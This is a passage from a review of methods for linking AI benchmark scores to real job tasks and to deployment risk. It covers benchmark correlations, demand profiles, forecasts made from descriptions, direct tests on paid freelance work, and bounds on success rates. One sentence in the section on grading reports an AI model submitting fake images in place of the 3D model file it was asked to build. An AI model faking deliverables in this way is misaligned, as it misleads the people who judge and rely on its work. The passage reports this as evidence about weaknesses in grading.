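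The uniformly high correlations are easier to explain. The 32 models include GPT-2, from 2019, and much stronger models such as Phi-4, which will score higher than GPT-2 on almost any test that involves reading. When one general factor, such as overall model strength, drives most scores, nearly every benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order. Manual ability had much the same effect on the exposure scores, and the same multiplication applies here. If two tasks each correlate at 0.9 with overall strength and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if one is translating poetry and the other is checking invoices. A correlation of 0.81 therefore doesn't show that a link between the two tasks is valid, because a researcher would have found about the same correlation with any other benchmark.

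Berriche and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the single underlying dimension that accounts for the most variation in their scores. That dimension explained 95% of the variance, which looks like an extreme case. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way.

The 95% probably overstates the general factor because of how they prepared the data. Their table has a row for each task and a column for each model, and they rescaled each column to the same average and spread. This removes the overall differences in strength between models and leaves mostly the tendency of all models to score low on the same tasks. After the reruns, for example, every model scored above 65% on SecBench, and none scored above 9% on CTI-Bench's task of extracting attack techniques. Rescaling the tasks instead, for the 21 tasks with the clearest figures,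 gives a first dimension that explains a little over 70% of the variance. Pairs of these tasks correlate at about 0.70 on average. The general factor is therefore still large, and a link between two of these tasks would have to be stronger than this factor alone would produce.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) provide a similar baseline for a wider set of tests. They collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of 120 benchmarks, they fitted one overall ability score per model to the other benchmarks, weighted equally, and used these scores to predict the ranking on the benchmark they had left out. The average Spearman correlation was 0.80, without any text matching. A proposed link to a particular benchmark should therefore predict the ranking better than this overall score does.

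The Mantel test is less vulnerable to this problem. It checks whether agreement is higher for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones, so a correlation that is equally high for every pair doesn't raise the Mantel correlation. But tasks can differ in how closely their results follow the general factor. If results on multiple-choice knowledge tests follow it closely and the tests also have similar texts, the Mantel correlation will still be too high.

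The general factor also helps least when people most need a prediction. A buyer usually compares a few strong models rather than GPT-2 and Phi-4. Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.7 across all models, entirely because of overall strength. If the buyer's candidates vary only a third as much in strength, and everything else stays the same, the correlation falls to

(0.7/9) / (0.7/9 + 0.3) ≈ 0.21

So a link that seemed excellent on a broad set of models could be almost useless for choosing between this year's leading ones.

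### Replacing text similarity with benchmark signatures

Wu and colleagues propose a different measure of how much two benchmarks overlap. It uses perplexity, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. For each benchmark, they searched ordinary web text for about 30 words whose perplexity, across the 32 models, best predicted the models' scores. They call this set of words the benchmark's signature. Two benchmarks overlap if the same models have high perplexity on both signatures.

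Signatures separate the categories better. Mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21, while the average was about 0.29 for benchmarks with the same function and 0.11 for those with different functions. Question format made almost no difference. But humanities benchmarks overlapped less with each other than with those in other categories. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of cultures they cover, which is plausible but hard to check.

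The method could also overfit, because it picks 30 words from about 340,000 candidates to explain only 32 scores, so a close fit to those scores means little. More reassuringly, when each model was left out in turn, the average error in its predicted score was 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.181 for guessing the average.

Signatures still can't replace text matching for linking benchmarks to jobs, because they require scores from dozens of models on both the benchmark and the job task. Nobody has such scores for a task like "negotiate contracts with suppliers". Anyone who did could compare the model rankings directly and would hardly need a signature.

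### Predicting the better model and predicting success

Even perfect ranking agreement doesn't show that a model can do a task. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a benchmark and 9%, 8% and 7% on the linked job task, the two rankings are identical, but even the best model fails the job task 91% of the time.

Real tasks can differ nearly this much. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to identify the attack techniques in a description. With matching settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79% on AthenaBench's version and 7% on CTI-Bench's. Two related tasks in *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark about library records, also differed in difficulty, but their rankings of 24 models had a correlation of 0.815. A librarian could use either task to choose a model, but would need results from the task the model will do to know how many records to check.

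The main evidence on success itself comes from a 2023 comparison of benchmarks with training data. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested whether a model does better on tasks that resemble its training data, as many researchers had assumed. They used several measures of similarity, including shared word pairs and embeddings. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tasks, none of the 30 correlations between similarity and performance was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The similarity measures didn't correlate significantly with each other either.

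The individual questions that a model answered correctly were also no closer to its training text than the ones it got wrong.

Similarity did matter when Yauney and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only its language. A model trained mostly on English did best on the English version, and its accuracy fell as they translated more of each text. They then kept the texts almost the same and changed the question. The model could easily tell whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, but it did no better than guessing when asked whether the post was made before or after noon. The text was about equally close to the training data in both cases, so comparing texts could not have predicted the difference.

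They used models with at most about 7 billion parameters and warn that similarity might matter more for larger ones. But the before-noon example doesn't depend on size, because if a post doesn't contain the information needed to answer, a larger model can't recover it.

### Removing general ability

Since a general factor can make any link look good, a better test removes it first. Lin and Lin did this with 8,099 pairs of tasks from BIG-bench, using results from 30 configurations of older models. They estimated how well each model should do given its general ability, then checked whether the same models did better or worse than expected on tasks with similar descriptions. The association was 0.014, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.50. The association was also near zero, at 0.020, without removing general ability, so the general factor had not inflated the link in this case.

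In a separate check, Lin and Lin tested whether embeddings could recognise related tasks. They took 23 newer tasks, each a harder successor to a known older one, and used embeddings to look for the predecessors. The average precision, which is high when the right pairs come near the top of the list, was 0.54 with their smaller embedding model, compared with about 0.04 for a random order. The embeddings were often good at finding tasks of the same kind, so a failure to recognise related tasks doesn't explain why similar descriptions were almost no help in predicting results in the larger test.

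The older models make the zero less conclusive. On BIG-bench, an overall ability score predicted how models ranked on a left-out task with a Spearman correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.80 on the developer-reported scores. Rankings on single BIG-bench tasks may be too noisy for any description to predict.

Lin and Lin got a more encouraging result with newer models and 14 benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They used descriptions of the benchmarks to predict which models would do unusually well on a left-out benchmark, given their general level. The predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual results. When they shuffled the descriptions among the benchmarks 200 times, the correlation averaged 0.36 and never exceeded 0.45. The correct descriptions helped, but the shuffled ones still produced about three quarters of the correlation on average. The 14 benchmarks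 also include two pairs of closely related tests, such as two versions of the AIME mathematics test. Descriptions may work well for matching two versions of the same test but be of little use when the similarity between tests is less obvious.

### Similar questions within one benchmark

Other researchers have compared single questions, which avoids differences in scoring between benchmarks. In the Microsoft study *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues tested whether the same models tend to get questions with similar embeddings right. They found a significant relationship in only one of four benchmarks, CNN/Daily Mail, where models summarise news stories. That benchmark's scoring depends on picking out the right names and facts, so the subject of a story may affect the result directly.

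They found no such relationship for HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They suspect the embeddings reflected similarities between the answer options rather than the reasoning needed to choose one.

The fourth benchmark, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. For each question, a person has written down why an earlier model got it wrong, for example because it "did not add up the losses from both sets". These explanations predicted which questions would get similar results, but the text of the questions didn't. Two questions about different subjects can both require addition, and a model that adds badly will tend to fail both. This suggests that a description of what a task demands may be a better basis for a link than the task's text, although ANLI's explanations had an advantage because people wrote them after seeing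 a model fail.

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, shortened four benchmarks by removing questions until no two of the remaining ones had very similar embeddings. Removing 64% to 82% of the questions left the ranking of 66 models almost unchanged, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 to 0.98.

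On average, random selections of the same size matched the full ranking slightly better than the selection made by removing questions with similar embeddings. If such questions were interchangeable, removing the extra ones should have worked better than random selection. From further checks, Kjorvezir and colleagues conclude that questions with similar embeddings tend to share a category and difficulty level but can't replace one another.

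### Why the results differ

The correlation of 0.516 in cybersecurity and the association near zero on BIG-bench don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different texts, models and kinds of task.

One difference between the studies is the amount of text they compared. Berriche and colleagues averaged the embeddings of whole sets of questions, while Lin and Lin used only the name and a description of each BIG-bench task. A job task is usually described in a single sentence, so linking it to a benchmark is more like the BIG-bench comparison, in which similarity did not predict results.

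Results on single questions are also less reliable than results on whole tasks. Each model's answer is scored only as right or wrong, and Ailem and colleagues had between 8 and 14 models per benchmark. With so little data, even questions that make the same demands will often get different results. A study of single questions should therefore find a weaker relationship than a study of whole tasks, even if text similarity is equally informative in both.

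Similarity also has to vary between pairs to predict anything. The cybersecurity tasks include several that are closely related and others that have little in common. In the Chicago data, most similarity values fell within a narrow range, and pairs from the same category were about as similar as pairs from different categories.

The last difference is how "similar" is defined. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark for embedding models, categorizes tasks by what a model has to do, such as grouping texts or ordering search results. Across 93 models, the average rank correlation was 0.67 between tasks in the same category and 0.51 between tasks in different ones. But the correlation among grouping tasks was only 0.47, lower than the average between tasks in different categories. Even categories based on the kind of work don't always predict similar results, and cosine similarity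 usually reflects the subject more than the work.

The most useful of these designs for testing a proposed link is the one that controls for general ability. It needs results for perhaps 20 strong models on the linked benchmark, the job task and several unrelated benchmarks. If the linked benchmark predicts the job results no better than the average of the unrelated ones, the text match has added nothing, even if the correlation is high.

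## Comparing task demands and testing the work directly

On the ANLI benchmark, explanations of an earlier model's failures predicted which questions would get similar results, but the wording of the questions didn't. That is a reason to compare what tasks require instead of how people describe them. Evaluators can also skip the comparison and have AI systems do samples of the work, though this takes more resources.

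### Abilities as a middle layer

Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, point out that lists of work tasks and lists of AI benchmarks look too different to match directly. Instead, they link 59 general work tasks, taken from O*NET and two surveys of workers, and 328 AI benchmarks to the same 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning, visual processing and communication.

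Comparing task demands can connect texts that have almost nothing in common. Hardly anyone plays Go for a living, so comparing wording would not link a Go benchmark to any job. But playing Go well takes memory, learning and planning, which many jobs also need.

People made the links. For each work task, six researchers from fields including psychology, economics and computer science marked the abilities that they considered absolutely necessary. They discussed the results and then repeated the exercise. An ability counts as required if at least two of the six marked it. For "Calculate prices, costs or budgets", all six marked quantitative and logical reasoning, and no other ability got more than one vote. "Resolving conflicts and negotiating" ended up with seven required abilities:

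| Ability | Votes out of six |
|---|---|
| Communication | 6 |
| Emotion and self-control | 6 |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | 6 |
| Comprehension and expression | 5 |
| Metacognition | 4 |
| Planning and acting | 3 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 2 |

Of these seven, the contract-law questions in the opening example probably require mainly comprehension and reasoning.

The method also loses information because it marks each ability only as required or not required. For negotiation, reasoning received two votes and communication received six, yet both count equally. The method would also mark both adding up a bill and solving an olympiad problem as requiring quantitative reasoning, despite the difference in difficulty.

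A group of AI researchers judged which abilities each benchmark requires. Tolan and colleagues then calculate an intensity for each ability i:

a_i = Σ_j r_ij / Σ_i Σ_j r_ij

Here r_ij is 1 if benchmark j requires ability i and 0 otherwise, so a_i is the ability's share of all the links between benchmarks and abilities. The formula does not include model scores. If researchers published 20 new navigation benchmarks because robots kept getting lost, the intensity of navigation would rise.

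Tolan and colleagues measured research activity because scores from different kinds of benchmark are hard to compare. They acknowledge that research activity may be a poor guide to future progress, since breakthroughs don't always come where researchers work hardest. Their exposure score therefore shows which occupations depend on the abilities that AI researchers were working on, whether or not the work was succeeding.

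An occupation's score is the average of these intensities, weighted by how much the occupation relies on each ability. A surgeon and someone who screens offensive images both rely on sight, but the surgeon also needs skilled hands, which lowers the surgeon's score if AI research on movement is less intense. However, an average lets one ability make up for another. If a job relied equally on sight and hands, and hands had an intensity of zero, the job would get a score of half the intensity for sight, even if nobody could do any of it without hands.

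*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) presents an index that uses results as well as activity. It links progress on language, reasoning, vision and multimodal benchmarks to 52 human abilities, and then to occupations. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) also bases one of its exposure measures on benchmark progress.

Using progress fixes the problem with the navigation example, but a model can improve a lot and still fail most of the time. A rise from 5% to 25% is twice as large as one from 85% to 95%. Progress also tends to come in jumps, at different points on different benchmarks. Tolan and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier index by Felten and colleagues, which fitted a straight line to each benchmark's results.

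### Rating how much a task demands

A demand profile records how much of each ability a task requires, instead of only whether it requires any. The most developed version is ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built partly on Tolan and colleagues' list of abilities. *Nature* published the study in 2026. The method has five steps:

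1. Write a rubric for each of 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as quantitative reasoning. Five are kinds of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level.
2. Have GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on all 18 demands. The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
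3. Run a model on the questions. For each demand, plot its success rate against the level, using only questions on which no other demand has a higher rating.
4. Fit a curve to each plot and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability, and its 18 abilities form an ability profile.
5. To predict the result on a new question, have GPT-4o rate the question and give the ratings to a classifier trained on the same model's earlier successes and failures.

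The curve in step 4 has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^{k(d − a)})

where d is the demand level, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply success falls. When d equals a, the probability is 0.5. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, so it answers about half the questions at that level, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. Adding a thousand hard questions to the test would lower its average score but should leave the 4.3 about the same.

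About a tenth as many people could answer a question at each level as at the level below, so the levels also have a rough meaning outside AI.

An invented pair of tasks shows what a profile can capture that a similarity score misses:

- Using the attached invoices, work out what the supplier charged for each part last year.
- Using the attached invoices, work out what the supplier will accept for each part next year.

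The two sentences differ by only a few words, so an embedding model would probably give them a very high cosine similarity. Their demand ratings might look like this, next to the abilities of an invented model:

| Demand | Charged last year | Will accept next year | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Knowing what one doesn't know | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
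| Knowledge of business | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |

The model should manage the first task but will probably fail the second, because it is weak at working out what other people want and being good with numbers doesn't make up for this. The table also suggests what to test before using the model to prepare for a negotiation.

### How well demand profiles predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models, from the weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. They used a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the demand ratings with a predictor based on word embeddings and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text of the question. These are the averages, with more weight on the stronger models:

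| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, embeddings of a question's text predict success about as well as the demand ratings do. On new benchmarks, the embeddings fall behind and do slightly worse than guessing. Most links between evaluations and jobs resemble the new-benchmark case, since the job task isn't in the data used to build the link.

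The 0.480 shouldn't count heavily against embeddings in general, because the baseline is weak. It averages GloVe vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives a word the same numbers in every context. Averaging also ignores word order, so "the buyer paid the supplier" and "the supplier paid the buyer" get the same vector. A modern embedding model might do better.

The fine-tuned language model is a fairer comparison because it uses the whole question. The demand ratings still predict success better on new benchmarks, but the size of their advantage depends on which model is being predicted. For GPT-4o, the ratings score 0.826 and the fine-tuned model 0.740. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.710 and 0.704. Most of today's leading models reason at length before answering, as o1 does, so the GPT-4o result may overstate the ratings' advantage for them.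 Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few very hard questions to separate what the strongest models can and can't do, which adding harder questions could fix.

The demand ratings have a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how closely predicted success rates match actual ones. On new benchmarks, the average gap between the two was about 4 percentage points with the ratings, 11 with embeddings and 12 with the fine-tuned model. For o1, the gap was 1.5 points with the ratings and 9.5 with the fine-tuned model. Someone deciding how many answers to check needs a realistic failure rate more than a good ranking of questions by how likely the model is to succeed.

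Microsoft's post about the study, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which isn't a share of correct predictions and was measured on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.826.

Some of the predictive power also comes from the form of the questions. Besides the 18 demands, the classifier receives a number for how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options. Zhou and colleagues expect this number, together with the ratings for unusualness and length, to account for an important part of the predictability. Work such as negotiation has no answer options, so predictions about it can't use the number for guessing difficulty.

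### Whether a language model's ratings bring back the problem

GPT-4o rates the demands by reading text, so its ratings could have the same weaknesses as text matching. For example, it may give a question full of legal terms a high rating for legal knowledge even if the answer is in the first line.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on 50 questions per demand. Three people rated each question and then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement was lowest, at 0.75, for applied knowledge (medicine, law, business and engineering), which is the kind of knowledge that matters most for many jobs.

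The agreement is encouraging but not independent, since the five people who took turns rating co-wrote the study. People reading the same text can also make the same mistake as the model. If a question looks hard but a common trick solves it, both may overrate its difficulty.

The predictions are better evidence because the ratings were tested against results that GPT-4o didn't see when rating. If GPT-4o had mostly rated the subject, its ratings would probably have failed on new benchmarks, as the word embeddings did. Instead, its ratings worked less well on new benchmarks but still worked. The weakness may therefore partly return, but researchers can measure how much it matters, which they can't do when nobody has recorded results for the linked task.

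Even good ratings on this battery may not carry over to work. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones, because these are hard to grade automatically, but much professional work consists of such tasks. O*NET statements also leave out so much that a rater would have to imagine most of the task. Collecting ten real examples of the task and rating those would be better. The spread of the ratings would show how much difficulty varies within one task statement.

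As with exposure ratings, a second rater model would be a cheap check.

### Predicting scores from a description

Demand ratings suggest that text contains information about difficulty that ordinary similarity scores don't use. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* by checking whether a language model could predict a benchmark score from a description alone, without any of the questions.

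They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, a language model described the task, data, scoring and prompting method. They removed the benchmark's name and all results from the descriptions, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. An audit of 60 descriptions found one that failed the check on names and none that revealed the score.

The predictors included GPT-5, the smaller open-weight model Qwen3-32B and two methods that use embeddings of the descriptions. The "nearest neighbours" method is very close to linking by text, because it predicts a benchmark's score from the scores of the benchmarks with the most similar descriptions. The average errors, in points, were:

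| Predictor | Results from 2023–2024 | Results from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Embeddings, nearest neighbours | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Embeddings, decision trees | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Guessing the average every time | 21.4 | 23.0 |

On the 2025 results, nearest neighbours reduced the error by only 8% compared with guessing the average, while GPT-5 reduced it by 36% using the same descriptions. The embeddings came from E5-Mistral-7B, a much stronger model than GloVe, so an outdated baseline is a less likely explanation for the gap here.

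The comparison doesn't isolate the information in the text, however, because GPT-5 also has a lot of background knowledge about how language models behave, such as which kinds of question they often get wrong. The embedding methods had only about two thousand examples to train on. Qwen3-32B, which presumably has less of this knowledge, did little better than the embeddings. Descriptions seem to help most when the reader already understands what makes a task hard for AI.

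GPT-5 could also have done well by remembering published results, so Park and colleagues had it predict 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success.

An error of 15 points is still large. If GPT-5 predicts a score of 75, an actual score of 60 or 90 would be unsurprising, and work at those two levels could need very different amounts of checking. The task is hard for people as well. Seven PhD students who tried it on 20 descriptions each had an average error of 19.6 points, against 21.7 for guessing the average score. GPT-5 was more useful for comparing parts of one benchmark under the same settings, where it often predicted which part would get the lower score. Park and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to choose which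 benchmarks to run, rather than to replace running them.

Park and colleagues attributed 32% of the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy to underestimating how mistakes add up over several steps, and 22% to assuming that a model's general ability would carry over to the task. Forecasts of success at work could go wrong in the same ways. Most jobs involve many steps, and a model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes only about 60% of its attempts.

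A model's rating of its own skill seems to be a worse guide. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on predicting facts about people or things from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. A model's self-rating, based on a description of the task, predicted its success comparatively poorly. The spread of its answers was a better predictor, even without knowing which answers were right.

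Ren and colleagues also found large differences between tasks that used the same table. For GPT-4o-mini, the choice of table explained only 19% of the variation in success. A model could do very well at predicting one column and no better than chance at another, even though the two tasks shared a subject and most of their text. When they compared each result with that of a conventional model trained on the data, the table explained 53%. So the subject matters for how skilled the model is, but much of its success depends on how predictable the answer is, which a description of the subject won't usually mention.

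### Starting from the work

Several benchmarks avoid the matching problem by giving an AI system a piece of work to do. The result applies directly to that work, so nobody has to argue that the test resembles it.

GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based each assignment on work they produced on the job. The full set has at least 30 assignments per occupation, and a smaller public set has five per occupation, for a total of 220. Experts in the field grade the results.

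The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects that clients paid for, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, presents it as a way to find out whether progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning translates into economic value. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

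When the index came out in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. Import AI (2026) reports that the best rate had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Newer models have come out since.

The setup changed along with the models. A Chinese-language account, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes a second agent that acted as a demanding client, checking the work and sending it back for changes. Because Fable 5 costs more to run, it could spend up to $150 per project, while the other new models could spend up to $50. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% therefore measures the progress of whole systems, and some of Fable 5's lead over other models may come from its larger budget.

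Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. It succeeded on about 35 of them. Even if it had failed the other 22, its success rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest.

### Exams that a language model writes

Real assignments are expensive to collect. In the Brookings working paper *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) propose having a language model write practical exams directly from O*NET tasks. They started with about 2,000 core tasks in business and finance, computing, and management. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the tools and materials that an exam for each task would need, then kept the 149 tasks (7%) that required only text and data and could be tested remotely.

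A language model then wrote the instructions, the test materials, the answer key and a program to score the answers. Automatic checks rejected exams that made no sense or whose answer key didn't get full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid exam for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and o3 for only 16%.

del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler gave the exams to 13 models. Those released in 2024 averaged 40.5% and those from 2025 averaged 66.5%. Part of the improvement comes from following instructions. GPT-4o gave an invalid answer in 49% of cases, often by explaining how to do the exam instead of doing it. The results date from November 2025, so they say little about current models, but the exams are cheap to rerun.

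Four of the scores are especially interesting for text matching:

| O*NET task | Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and manage biomass plant budgets | Biomass power plant managers | 30.3% |
| Prepare and manage distance learning program budgets | Distance learning coordinators | 85.6% |
| Calculate revenue, sales, and expenses, using financial accounting or spreadsheet software | Online merchants | 12.9% |
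| Calculate purchase subtotals, taxes, and shipping costs for submission to customers | Online merchants | 81.0% |

The two budget tasks use almost the same words, but their scores differ by 55 points, so the distance learning result would have been a poor predictor of the biomass result.

This is weaker evidence against text matching than it seems, because each task had at most three exams. One exam that was unusually hard, or had a flaw the checks missed, could produce most of the gap. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler suggest that models are good at discussing financial work but bad at doing the calculations. The 81.0% for calculating subtotals and taxes doesn't fit that explanation well. Writing ten exams for each budget task would show whether the gap comes from the tasks or only from the exams.

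The exams also depend on how the task is worded, because the model that writes them is given little more than the one-line task statement, the occupation and its usual level of education. It has to fill in the rest, such as what managing a plant's budget involves. If it produces a simple spreadsheet exercise, a high score means only that other models can do simple spreadsheet exercises. A plant manager should review the exam before anyone treats it as a test of the job. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that much validation remains.

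### What a direct test leaves to infer

Testing a model directly on the work avoids inferring its performance from text similarity, but the result still covers only the work in the sample. Five assignments per occupation are very few. If a model succeeds on four of them, its success rate on similar assignments could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. With 24 successes out of 30, the range is still 61% to 92%. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per field, so its overall result of 16.1% is reasonably informative about the whole collection but not about a single field such as architecture.

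The samples also aren't random. Freelance projects are jobs that a client could describe and hand over to a stranger, and the Brookings exams cover the 7% of tasks that need no tools. Applying the results to other tasks requires arguing that those tasks are similar, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Demand ratings could help, because the argument is stronger if the untested tasks have the same demand profiles as the tested ones than if they only share a job title.

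Benchmark tasks can also require less context than real work. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. An employee often has to find out what the task is, whom to ask and when a request has changed. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that on GDPval, models seemed to do worse in many occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on guessing what a client really wants.

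Grading is the last weak point, because open-ended work has no answer key. Experts are expensive, so OpenAI trained an automated grader for GDPval, but Transformer notes that its researchers don't regard it as a full substitute for experts. On the Remote Labor Index, according to 新智元, AI judges that had been adjusted to match human judgements of older models overstated Opus 4.8's success rate by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5's by a factor of nearly 3. They ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they accepted almost one in five of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted about one in 16.

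The AI judges failed partly because checking the work takes many of the same abilities as doing it. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object. A judge could notice this only by opening the model file and inspecting the shape.

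## Using a linked benchmark to judge deployment risk

People who review deployments often match each task a system will do, or each harm it might cause, to a benchmark with a similar description, and treat its score on that benchmark as evidence about that task or harm. They do this to avoid testing the system on everything it will do.

A high score suggests few mistakes if the benchmark resembles a useful task, such as checking invoices, but more danger if it resembles a harmful one, such as writing malware. A cautious reviewer therefore needs the lowest plausible success rate for useful tasks and the highest plausible rate for harmful ones. A link based on text similarity usually leaves a wide range of plausible rates.

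### What links to 40 of 100 tasks can show

Suppose a firm wants an agent to do 100 purchasing tasks equally often. Text matching finds a benchmark for 40 of them and none for the other 60. The agent scores 90% on each benchmark, and a hand check suggests that 80% of the links are right.

Assume for now that success carries over fully wherever a link is right. There are 32 such tasks, which contribute 32 × 0.9 = 28.8 expected successes. A wrong link tells us nothing about its task, so the other 8 linked tasks could contribute anything from 0 to 8. Success on the 40 linked tasks therefore lies between

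28.8/40 = 72% and 36.8/40 = 92%

The 60 unlinked tasks could add anything from 0 to 60 successes, so the range over all 100 tasks is 28.8% to 96.8%.

In general, let c be the share of tasks with a link, p the share of links that are right and s the benchmark score. The success rate lies between

c × p × s and 1 − c × p × (1 − s)

The distance between these limits is 1 − cp, or 68 percentage points here. The score doesn't appear in it, so a better score moves the range without narrowing it. Other evidence has very different effects:

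| Extra evidence | Range over all 100 tasks | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% to 96.8% | 68 |
| A new model that scores 100% on the linked benchmarks | 32% to 100% | 68 |
| Correct links for all 40 linked tasks, with the same 90% score | 36% to 96% | 60 |
| Direct tests of 20 random unlinked tasks, with 14 successes | 56.2% to 89.7% | 33.5 |
| Benchmarks for all 100 tasks, with 80% of the links right | 72% to 92% | 20 |
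| Direct tests that accurately measure 70% success on the 60 unlinked tasks | 70.8% to 78.8% | 8 |

The unlinked tasks account for 60 of the range's 68 points, so testing even a small sample of them narrows the range more than perfecting the existing links would. With 14 successes in 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the unlinked tasks is 46% to 88%, which gives the fourth row.

The firm could also ignore the links and test 20 tasks drawn at random from all 100. If the agent succeeded on 15, the 95% interval would be about 51% to 91%. That is only slightly wider than the interval in the fourth row, and it doesn't require assuming that benchmark success carries over.

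Without that assumption, the 32 correctly linked tasks could also have any success rate, and the range would be 0% to 100%. The earlier cybersecurity results showed that one model can get very different scores on two versions of the same task. If success on the correctly linked tasks were only half the benchmark score, the lower limit would fall from 28.8% to 14.4%. It therefore makes sense to use most of the direct tests on unlinked tasks and a few on linked ones.

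Testing a single high-stakes task may narrow the range of possible harm the most. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, and a failure costs $10 on 99 of them and $100,000 on the last, changing a supplier's bank details. For each run through all 100, the expected loss is at most $990 from the 99 tasks and up to $100,000 from the bank task. If the bank task has no link to the benchmark, testing it repeatedly reduces the uncertainty about losses far more than testing all the others. About 300 varied attempts without a failure would put its failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and its expected loss below about $1,000.

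### Benchmark questions and the EU's risk categories

Now suppose the 100 tasks are things an attacker might want done. The cautious figure is then 96.8%. A reviewer who assumed the system would fail at all the unlinked tasks would report at most 36.8%. The 60-point difference would come from treating the lack of a test as evidence of safety.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), a large mapping of benchmarks to hazards, shows both this danger and the opposite one, in which a loose link makes a harmless result look relevant. It compares benchmark questions with the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The Code lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess.

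The study used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, BBQ, TruthfulQA (a test of common false beliefs) and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions written by experts). A language model marked which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each question tested. To choose and check the model, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched theirs most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

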